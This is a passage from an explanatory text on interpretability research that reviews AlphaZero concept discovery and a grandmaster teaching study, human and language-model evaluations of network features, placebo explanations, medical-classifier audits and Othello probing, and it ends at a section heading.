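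The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states from 17,184 positions and calculated the rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe them all. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. They took the extra directions as a sign that these two late layers might hold concepts absent from human play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) later reported a result consistent with this choice for another chess network, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

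### Testing the concepts on a weaker network

Before involving any people, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to a weaker chess player, an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training. As the student they took the latest version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student to minimise

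$$\sum_{x \in \text{training set}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the list of probabilities that a network gives to the possible moves in position $x$, and KL measures how far apart two such lists are. They then counted how often student and teacher preferred the same move in the test set.

A student that copies a much stronger player will probably improve regardless of which positions it studies. Schut and colleagues therefore trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested both students on the concept's prototypes and on random positions. The student trained on the concept improved more on the prototypes than the one trained on random positions. It also improved on random positions, so part of what it learned was useful in chess generally. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played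 the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

This filter, including the condition that the student must start below 20%, removed 97.6% of the concepts. The remaining concepts have better evidence behind them than a vector that merely satisfies the inequalities, because their examples share something that a network can learn from some of them and apply to others. However, the student learns only from positions and moves, and the vector is used only to choose which positions it sees.

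### Comparing the concepts with human games

The second filter removes concepts that people probably know already. Schut and colleagues calculated two sets of basis directions, $u_i^h$ from the hidden states for human games and $u_i^a$ from those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score compares how well a concept vector can be rebuilt from each set:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

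If the best reconstruction from human games leaves an error of 0.5 and the best from AlphaZero's games leaves 0.3, the score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The score measures novelty indirectly. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, and the human set depends on which positions arose in a sample of games. Grandmasters may understand an idea they rarely get to play, or know all its parts but seldom combine them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as a sacrifice for long-term advantage, and still be new in the positions where it applies.

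In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

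### Before and after the lesson

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. The experiment had three phases:

1. The player tries to find the best continuation in each of the first puzzles.
2. The player sees the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero calculated.
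3. The player tries to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They didn't name or describe the concepts to the players, or tell them which puzzles shared a concept. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. The second phase had 12 puzzles to study, so players had about five minutes for each. Players got no credit for a correct move if their reasoning was wrong.

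| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |

The published table lists the fourth player's score after the lesson as 7 of 15, which is 47%. But the table also lists the gain as 6%, and the preprint lists the final score as 44%, both of which fit 7 of 16.

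### A concept that a player learned

Schut and colleagues illustrate one of the learned concepts with two puzzles from the first phase. In the first, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5 and retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6. The only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves the king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it is still on h7.

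In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and afterwards called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The idea shared by the two puzzles is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but concede that the exact connection may not be obvious. They also fitted a graph relating the vector to human-labelled concepts, and found links to space (how much of the board a side controls) and to recapturing pieces. These links connect the vector to familiar ideas but don't give players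 a definition they could apply.

A rise from none to two is also weak evidence about a single concept. A player who had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle and learned nothing would solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. Across 13 such concepts, this would happen about once on average.

The preprint also describes a concept that the player did not learn. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Failure to learn is hard to interpret, because the vector may be meaningless, the four examples may have been too few, or the concept may be real but too difficult to learn in an hour. Only one player studied each concept, so it's unclear from the scores whether a concept was hard in general or only for that player.

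### How large the gain is

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, an increase from 25% to 46%. If one treats every puzzle as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{52} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{52}} \approx 0.092,$$

which gives a gain of 21 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 39.

But the puzzles are not independent, because each player solved many of them and some players learn more than others. Treating each player as a single observation allows for this. The players' average gain is 22 points and the standard deviation is 15, so the standard error is $15/\sqrt{4} = 7.5$. With only four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from about −1 to 46. With 7 of 15 for the fourth player, it would run from about 1 to 45, so whether the interval includes zero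 depends on a single puzzle. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

Schut and colleagues treat the 13 concepts as the units of analysis. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average matches the total gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Even the least varied whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error of about 0.32, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. That interval still excludes zero, but it is the most favourable case and ignores that each player worked on several of the concepts.

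The players probably improved, but the true gain could be anything from very small to very large. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. They write that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

### What the players may have learned

No group of grandmasters took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. The puzzles before and after the lesson were also different. They were assigned at random, so neither set was systematically easier, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two unusually hard ones could hide a gain or produce a false one.

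Priming is a more serious concern. The researchers had selected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and had kept concepts for which a weaker network usually chose a different move from AlphaZero. After studying a dozen solutions, a player could learn to distrust the natural move and look for a slow, surprising one. Suppose the first grandmaster did only this, and ruling out the natural move usually left three serious alternatives. Choosing among them at random would solve 4 of 12 puzzles on average, and the grandmaster solved 5. The requirement to give the right reason would make such guessing less successful. Schut and colleagues mention the possibility of priming, but argue that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway, which is plausible but not tested by their experiment.

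Players can learn from a strong program without anyone extracting a concept. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that after superhuman Go programs appeared, human players improved and began playing unconventional moves. The grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's best lines, which may be instructive in any complex position.

Solutions were also graded against the moves AlphaZero had chosen, so a player who found an equally good alternative would be marked wrong, and a player who became better at predicting AlphaZero's style would score higher. Predicting AlphaZero's move can differ from playing well, except in positions where only one plan keeps the advantage.

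Selecting the concepts for teachability doesn't bias the comparison between the two phases, but it limits the result to the small fraction of vectors whose examples had already taught a network something. The result provides little evidence about the thousands of vectors that a search like this might produce.

The experiment with the weaker network included a control student that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmaster study had no such control. A similar control for people could use AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising positions chosen without the concept vector. Researchers could also teach one concept and test another. If the first player had also taken the second player's puzzles, improvement on both sets would point to a general change in approach, while improvement only on the first player's own concepts would suggest that the examples had taught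 something specific.

Even that would show only that the examples share something that experts can learn. A different vector might have selected nearly the same examples. If a teacher chooses paintings by the colour of their frames, and frame colour happens to indicate the century, students may learn to recognise that century's style without learning anything about frames. Similarly, the vector could be good for finding instructive positions even if AlphaZero never uses it to choose a move.

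### Whether AlphaZero uses the vector

The preprint reports an intervention called amplification, in which the researchers strengthen a concept vector in the hidden states and look at the effect on AlphaZero's play. They did this only for concepts with human labels. The results support their method of finding vectors, because they show that it can find directions that influence play when people already know what to look for. The results don't show that any of the 13 vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles influences play, and the main text of the published article reports no amplification test for those vectors.

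Such a test wouldn't require a name for the concept. In the position where AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1, a researcher could remove the hidden state's component along the concept vector and see whether the network now prefers the natural rook capture. Removing components of the same size along other vectors would show whether any disturbance has this effect, and repeating the test in unrelated positions would show whether the change is specific to the concept. The size of the intervention would matter, because a large one might push the hidden states away from those the network normally produces.

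Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. The concepts could also be tested on unfamiliar kinds of positions from Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little help. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but close to amateur level in Chess960. If a discovered vector represents a general idea, it should still correspond to the same kinds of plan in Chess960.

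### Later work on chess concepts

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the search to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of hidden states, one from a good line and one from a worse line that starts in the same position. Its features are divided into a common part $c$ and a differentiating part $d$, and the training penalises

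$$\lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to be equal in both lines. The second makes it costly for a differentiating feature to be active in both.

The separation was weak. A probe for telling good lines from worse ones had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Poupart found features that seemed to respond to protected pieces and to threats by rooks, but he picked these examples by hand and didn't test whether players could learn from them.

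*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) involved players, but its concepts came from outside the network. In its method, BinProp, a language model writes small programs that answer yes or no about a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. BinProp keeps the programs that return yes more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and uses them to explain why the chess engine Stockfish ranks one move above another. The explanations are not presented as descriptions of the engine's internal reasoning.

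To test a motif, Press and Golubev check it on 24 new positions. Eight come after the better move and keep its advantage, eight come after a weaker alternative, and eight are near misses, which begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. For example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but it fails if the near misses also have that pawn. The average score was 3.1% when the researchers simply asked Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, for motifs, and 29.6% when they used BinProp.

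They also asked 15 titled players, none of them a grandmaster, which of two explanations better accounted for the difference between two positions. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. The experiment did not test whether the players learned anything from the explanations.

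Near misses would still be useful in a teaching experiment. Every puzzle the grandmasters saw after the lesson was a prototype of a concept they had just studied, so the concept always applied. A player who had only learned to prefer quiet regrouping moves could do well on such a test. If half the positions looked similar but called for the natural attacking move, the player would also have to know when the concept doesn't apply.

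## Asking people to recognise, predict with and use a concept

The grandmasters had to learn a concept well enough to find moves with it. Most studies with people require less. Participants may look at examples of a feature and say what the examples have in common, or read a description of the feature and predict what the network will do. A good score can reflect something about the network, but it can also come from what the participants already know, the examples a researcher picked or the wording of the question.

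Suppose a researcher has found a feature and wants to know whether "Canada" is a good name for it. These are the main tasks to choose from:

| Task | Score to beat | What a better score shows about the network | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the feature from its strongest examples | None, because any name counts | Little, until someone tests the name on new inputs | People find patterns in almost any small set |
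| Find the one example on which the feature is inactive | 20% with five examples | The inputs that activate the feature share something people can see | Surface cues, such as a repeated word |
| Rate how well the examples fit together | The rating of comparison features | The examples look more alike than those of the comparison features | Generous raters or clearer pictures |
| Predict from a description whether the feature is active | 50% if half the inputs activate it | The description fits the inputs that activate the feature | Inactive examples that are easy to rule out |
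| Predict the network's answer from an explanation | The score without the explanation | The explanation contains information about the network's behaviour | Hints that give away the right answer |
| Do a job with the explanation | Performance with an empty explanation | Nothing directly | Good teaching |

The first four tasks concern only the inputs that activate a feature, so they give evidence at the level of association.

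### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

To name a feature, researchers usually run the network on a large dataset and read the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer seemed to share one simple concept. The top sentences from a different dataset suggested another concept, and those from a collection of books suggested a third. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an overall average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have only one.

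For example, suppose a neuron responds to a mixture of cold weather, ice sports and French words. In travel writing, the strongest examples might all be about Quebec, and everyone would agree on the label "Canada". In sports reports, they might be about hockey matches in Sweden, and in novels, about French-speaking characters in the snow. Each label would fit the sentences people saw, but none would describe the full mixture that the neuron responds to.

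Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset-level concept direction, which tracks a concept only within one dataset, from a global one, which tracks it everywhere. The survey reports that BERT has some meaningful global directions, so some labels are still useful despite the illusion. But agreement between people who looked at the same list is weak evidence for a label, because their judgments all depend on the same dataset.

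A more varied dataset makes the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the strongest examples in each of its sets come from at least two of these datasets. It also concentrates on neurons that promote a particular next word, so each label can be checked against that word. The illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text.

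Even when varied, the strongest examples may be a small and unusual part of what activates a feature. If 1,000 passages activate the feature and only the top 50 are about Canada, the label "Canada" fits every passage on the researcher's list of top examples but only 5% of the passages that activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier human studies checked labels only against the strongest inputs. They instead estimate how well a label fits across all inputs to a vision model. This takes many more judgements, and paid online raters make mistakes, so the researchers use a statistical model of those mistakes to combine several ratings of the same image. The statistical model cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy to about a fifth.

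### Spotting the odd one out

An odd-one-out test does not require naming the concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. For each SAE feature, they drew four short passages that activate it and one that doesn't, and asked a judge to find the odd one out. They highlighted the words that activated the feature in the four passages and random words in the fifth.

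The human judges, who were the researchers, averaged 65% over 56 features, while guessing would average 20%. On the passages with the strongest activity they averaged 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So people can often see what a feature's passages have in common, even when nobody has described it.

The results for single features are less certain, because the judges saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. A judge who guessed would get at least 3 out of 10 right about a third of the time. A high score also doesn't distinguish a rich concept from a trivial one. If a feature is active on the word "the", four passages will have "the" highlighted and the fifth will have some other word highlighted, which makes the test very easy.

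Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If features were either on or off and had one meaning each, the judge should pick out that passage no more than 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model standing in for the human judge, picked it out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of the range and one from the weakest. A name that fits the strongest examples may therefore describe the weakest ones badly.

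### Rating how well the examples fit together

Ratings are quicker to collect, but they need a comparison, because a 4 out of 5 may only mean that the rater is generous. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings for an image classifier that computes its answer entirely from SAE features. Its score for "school bus", for example, sums contributions from features such as wheels and the colour yellow. Because the classifier uses these features by design, the ratings only had to show whether people could make sense of them.

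The researchers randomly chose 100 SAE features from an early layer and 100 from a late one, along with 60 channels, which are single units of the network without an SAE. Thirty-eight volunteers, split into ten groups, looked at the ten images that most activated each feature or channel and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. They rated the SAE features much higher than the channels.

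Each SAE feature also came in two versions, one with plain images and one with the relevant regions highlighted. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. The rating rose by 3 points for a feature that represents backgrounds and by 2.5 for one that represents upward-facing curves. These were among the four largest increases, and only about four people saw each version, so the true effects are probably smaller. Still, the features were the same in both versions, so a low rating can come from how a researcher presents a feature.

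Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also built an automatic measure of consistency, the C²-score. It relies on DINOv2, a separate vision network. For each image $I$, they average DINOv2's description of the highlighted region into a list of numbers $e_I$. The consistency of a feature is then

$$\sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J),$$

where $s_I$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on image $I$. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the features minus the consistency of a fake feature that highlights random regions. For 33 of the 38 volunteers, ratings correlated above 0.4 with the automatic measure. At 0.4, the measure accounts for 16% of the variation in a person's ratings, so it can rank large sets of features roughly but can't replace a person's verdict on one of them.

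### Predicting from a description

People can test a description of a feature by using it to predict whether the feature will be active on new inputs. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested descriptions of SAE features from a system that searches medical texts. Five medical experts each read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage, and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active on that passage. The feature was active on 15 of the 30 passages, and the experts' average answer was right for 27 of the 30.

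In all three mistakes, the feature was active on a passage where the experts expected it not to be, which suggests that a few descriptions were too narrow. With only 30 passages, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 73% to 98%. The features also came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is little evidence about the rest. Averaging the experts' judgments also gives better accuracy than relying on one expert. If five experts are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

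Predicting the network's answer is a harder test of an explanation, because it concerns what the network does and not just what activates a feature. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can make such predictions. The main difficulty is that people who know the subject can predict a good network's answers without any explanation. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of chest X-rays. A radiologist who is always right and ignores the explanation would predict 95% of its answers. If a researcher chose X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, her score would fall to 50%. An explanation showing that the classifier relies on a marker printed in the corner of the image could then raise her score by helping her predict its mistakes.

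Even this wouldn't show where the network represents the marker. To connect people's predictions with the network's internal computation, researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity that a judge predicts from its description, then let the network continue running. If the descriptions capture what matters, the network should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

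### Correcting a model's concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) let people correct a concept bottleneck model, whereas the corrections in the noisy-image experiments described earlier came from a dataset's labels. In one of its two studies, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave its own diagnosis and estimates for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The specialists could change any estimate with a slider and watch the model's diagnosis update. Half of them also saw a heat map of the image.

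All 93 changes came from seven of the 12 specialists, and only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but mostly did not improve the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model does not weigh the concepts as the specialists do. The specialists may also have changed too few concepts to improve the diagnosis. They adjusted about 2.5 concepts on each image where they changed any, whereas the bird model needed corrections to much larger parts of its list to reach its best results.

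The specialists' final diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model alone. Those who had used the sliders scored about the same (78.6%) as those who hadn't (78.0%). Nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so these specialists may do just as well unaided.

Specialists agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they adjusted concepts and 81.8% of the time on the others. Furby and colleagues read this as a sign that adjusting concepts keeps people from trusting the model too much. But the specialists chose when to use the sliders, and they probably used them more often when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same difference.

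The other study compared more groups. Its 104 participants, who were not professional players, each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had an accurate model, and the other half had one that made more mistakes because it had learned from cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Each of the four groups below appears once for each model, and the numbers are the percentage of moves that matched a standard strategy guide.

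| What the players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Advice, concepts and sliders: used the sliders | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Advice, concepts and sliders: did not use them | 86.6 | 75.7 |

In the games without a model, players scored 74.4%. Seeing the concepts improved play compared with advice alone (p = 0.042) and made players agree with the model more often (p = 0.036). Both tests are one-tailed, meaning they test for a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above the usual limit of 0.05. Using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy.

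Even a clear gain would mainly show that the information was useful to players. For example, telling a novice the correct total of her cards would help her whether or not the network used that total to choose its advice.

### Placebo explanations

People may also do better, or feel more satisfied, just because they received something that looks like an explanation. A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no new information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, cite a small study of a meal-recommendation app in which placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

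Their own experiment used chess puzzles. Participants recruited online practised on up to ten puzzles about forks and pins, two basic tactics, and then tried five more without help. During practice, everyone received the best move after a mistake. One group received no explanation. Another received a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. The score for a puzzle was

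$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}},$$

so that solving a puzzle in the minimum of two moves and 30 seconds gives 0.129.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the test, the group given useful explanations did better than the placebo group, but its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant. Researchers who measured only performance during practice would have recommended the placebo.

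Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants rated the useful explanations no higher for explanatory power than the placebos. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebos to be more satisfying than no explanation, but found no evidence of this. They suspect the explanations were annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Blackjack players in the study by Furby and colleagues gave similar answers to a questionnaire about the quality of explanations. With the accurate model, players who saw its concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, and those who received no explanation gave 0.74.

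The test scores come from only 70 people, and Shymanski and colleagues discarded 44% of the attempts because they were incomplete, very slow or full of mistakes. The experiment still shows that an explanation can teach people something without being true of a network, because no one had extracted the useful explanations from one. For a feature labelled "Canada", a suitable placebo would be an equally fluent description of another feature. If people perform just as well with that description, their success does not depend on what the "Canada" feature represents.

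### Physicians who audit a classifier

Physicians can judge how changes to an image affect a classifier, as well as which inputs activate a feature. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They used a second network to make realistic changes to a photograph of a skin lesion until the classifier gave a different answer. Dermatologists then compared the versions and named the medically meaningful differences.

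Dermatologists use some of these differences themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were undesirable, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Because altering the image changes the classifier's answer, this is evidence at the level of intervention, though the intervention is on the image and not on a hidden state. It can show that colour balance affects the diagnosis, but not which part of the network is responsible. The altered image may also differ from the original in several ways, and the difference a dermatologist notices may not be the one that changed the answer.

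Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, reduce this problem by separating the changes. Their image generator, StylEx, works with chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye. It learns from the classifier which visual attributes matter for the prediction and shows them one at a time. A panel of experts from several fields then suggests why each attribute is connected to the prediction. According to *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, the method can reveal attributes that experts might not readily identify, but its designers did not intend it to establish causes. An attribute can affect the prediction because of the disease or a social or technical difference between the patients in the dataset.

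### Where experts help and where they mislead

Experts notice distinctions that other people miss. Someone without medical training may see only that one mole is darker than another, while a dermatologist can describe how the pigment is arranged. A judge without this expertise might call a well-defined medical feature incoherent or give it a name so broad that it fits many other features.

Experts often disagree, as the titled players did when they compared explanations of chess positions. Furby and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified widely varying concepts, and a model using those concepts did worse than one using concepts the model had identified. A single expert's label may therefore reflect that person's training or habits. Averages can hide disagreement, so a study should report how often experts agreed as well as how often their combined answer was right.

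Experts can also be biased towards one answer for good professional reasons. The specialists in the skin study correctly identified 88% of the melanomas but only 68% of the harmless growths. Missing a melanoma is worse than mistaking a harmless growth for one, so calling doubtful cases malignant makes sense in a clinic. An expert who judges features with the same caution may see signs of cancer in too many of them.

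A feature that existing labels don't cover is harder still to judge. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their classifier's features with an existing set of human labels for the parts of objects. The set had no label for ships' masts, and its labels for dogs were too coarse for a feature that responded to the blaze, the pale stripe on some dogs' faces. People could easily recognise both features from the highlighted images, but a test based on the existing labels would have counted them as failures. A vocabulary of clinical terms can have similar gaps.

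The wording of the question can prevent some of these errors. A dermatologist should say no if asked whether background skin texture is a sign of melanoma, but may point to the texture straight away if asked what differs between two images that the classifier treats differently. A single rating of how plausible a feature seems would mix up the dermatologist's judgement about medicine with their judgement about the classifier.

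### Language models as judges

An SAE can have many thousands of features, too many for experts to examine, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge them. On the odd-one-out test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the 56 features much as the human judges did, with a correlation of 0.85. That is close to the correlation of 0.87 between two people on a set of 40 features, although each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature. The model mostly rated features as less interpretable than people did. Performance depended on the model, and the small Llama 3.1 8B found the odd passage only 27% of the time.

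When a language model acts as the judge, its written criteria can decide the verdict. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the judge is told to accept a feature only if it has one clear meaning, to be wary of vague descriptions such as "important words", and not to reward descriptions that cover only the topic of the whole sentence. These rules guard against labels that fit almost anything, but if a feature does track the topic of a sentence, the judge may reject an accurate description of it.

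When a language model has to predict another network's answers, it can succeed without relying much on the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with classifiers that sort texts by, for example, profession or emotion. They call the language model that makes the predictions a simulator. Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the categories, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. If a simulator predicts every correct answer and a share $x$ of the mistakes, its score is

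$$\frac{1 + x}{2},$$

so a score of 70% means that it predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen a single one of its answers. Presumably both found the same texts misleading.

Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. In a comparison using biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's main concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used words such as "professor" and "faculty", which counted against that category. Simulators scored 71.2% with either description. The clearest gains came on texts whose emotions were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own knowledge.

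An earlier study by Poché and other colleagues had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to infer what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test whether this was enough, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the category, explaining the answer "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it reveals what Class_0 stands for, and it scored higher than every real method. Hiding the names therefore rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean.

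Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline, using more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge. Their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, because the simulators they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they could probably also answer more questions from prior knowledge, so the baseline would matter at least as much for them.

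## Tests on models where the answer is known or there is nothing to find

Researchers can check a test for concepts by running it on a network or feature in which there is nothing to find, such as the untrained networks in the earlier swap tests. The score should be low. This check resembles giving people a placebo explanation to see whether they do better merely because they received something. Researchers can also run the test on a model whose concepts they already know, to see whether it finds them. A useful test has to pass both checks, because one that always gives a low score would pass the first and one that always gives a high score would pass the second.

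### A network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move from the moves so far. The network saw only the names of squares, such as "E3", not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also tried removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves from the training data. The rate was then only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

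A short program can work out the true board after any list of moves. This provides ground truth for every square, which is empty, black or white. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the squares from the hidden states, and trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. These are the shares of squares that the probes got wrong after the seventh layer:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
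|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Non-linear | 26.2% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe did badly on the random network, so most of its success on the trained network depends on what that network learned, rather than on any ability the probe might have to work out the board from the moves by itself.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the hidden state $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square. They did this in small steps,

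$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. Flipping one disc can make several moves legal and others illegal. The rules therefore predict a whole set of moves, which is harder to match by accident than a single word such as "Paris".

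Some of the edited boards cannot be reached by legal play, and the predicted moves followed the edited board even then. The network can't have learned which moves are legal on such a board from a game, since no game contains it. The edited hidden states are probably unlike those the network normally produces, so a hidden pathway might be responsible for the predictions, but it would have to produce the right moves for many unreachable boards.

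### Mine and yours instead of black and white

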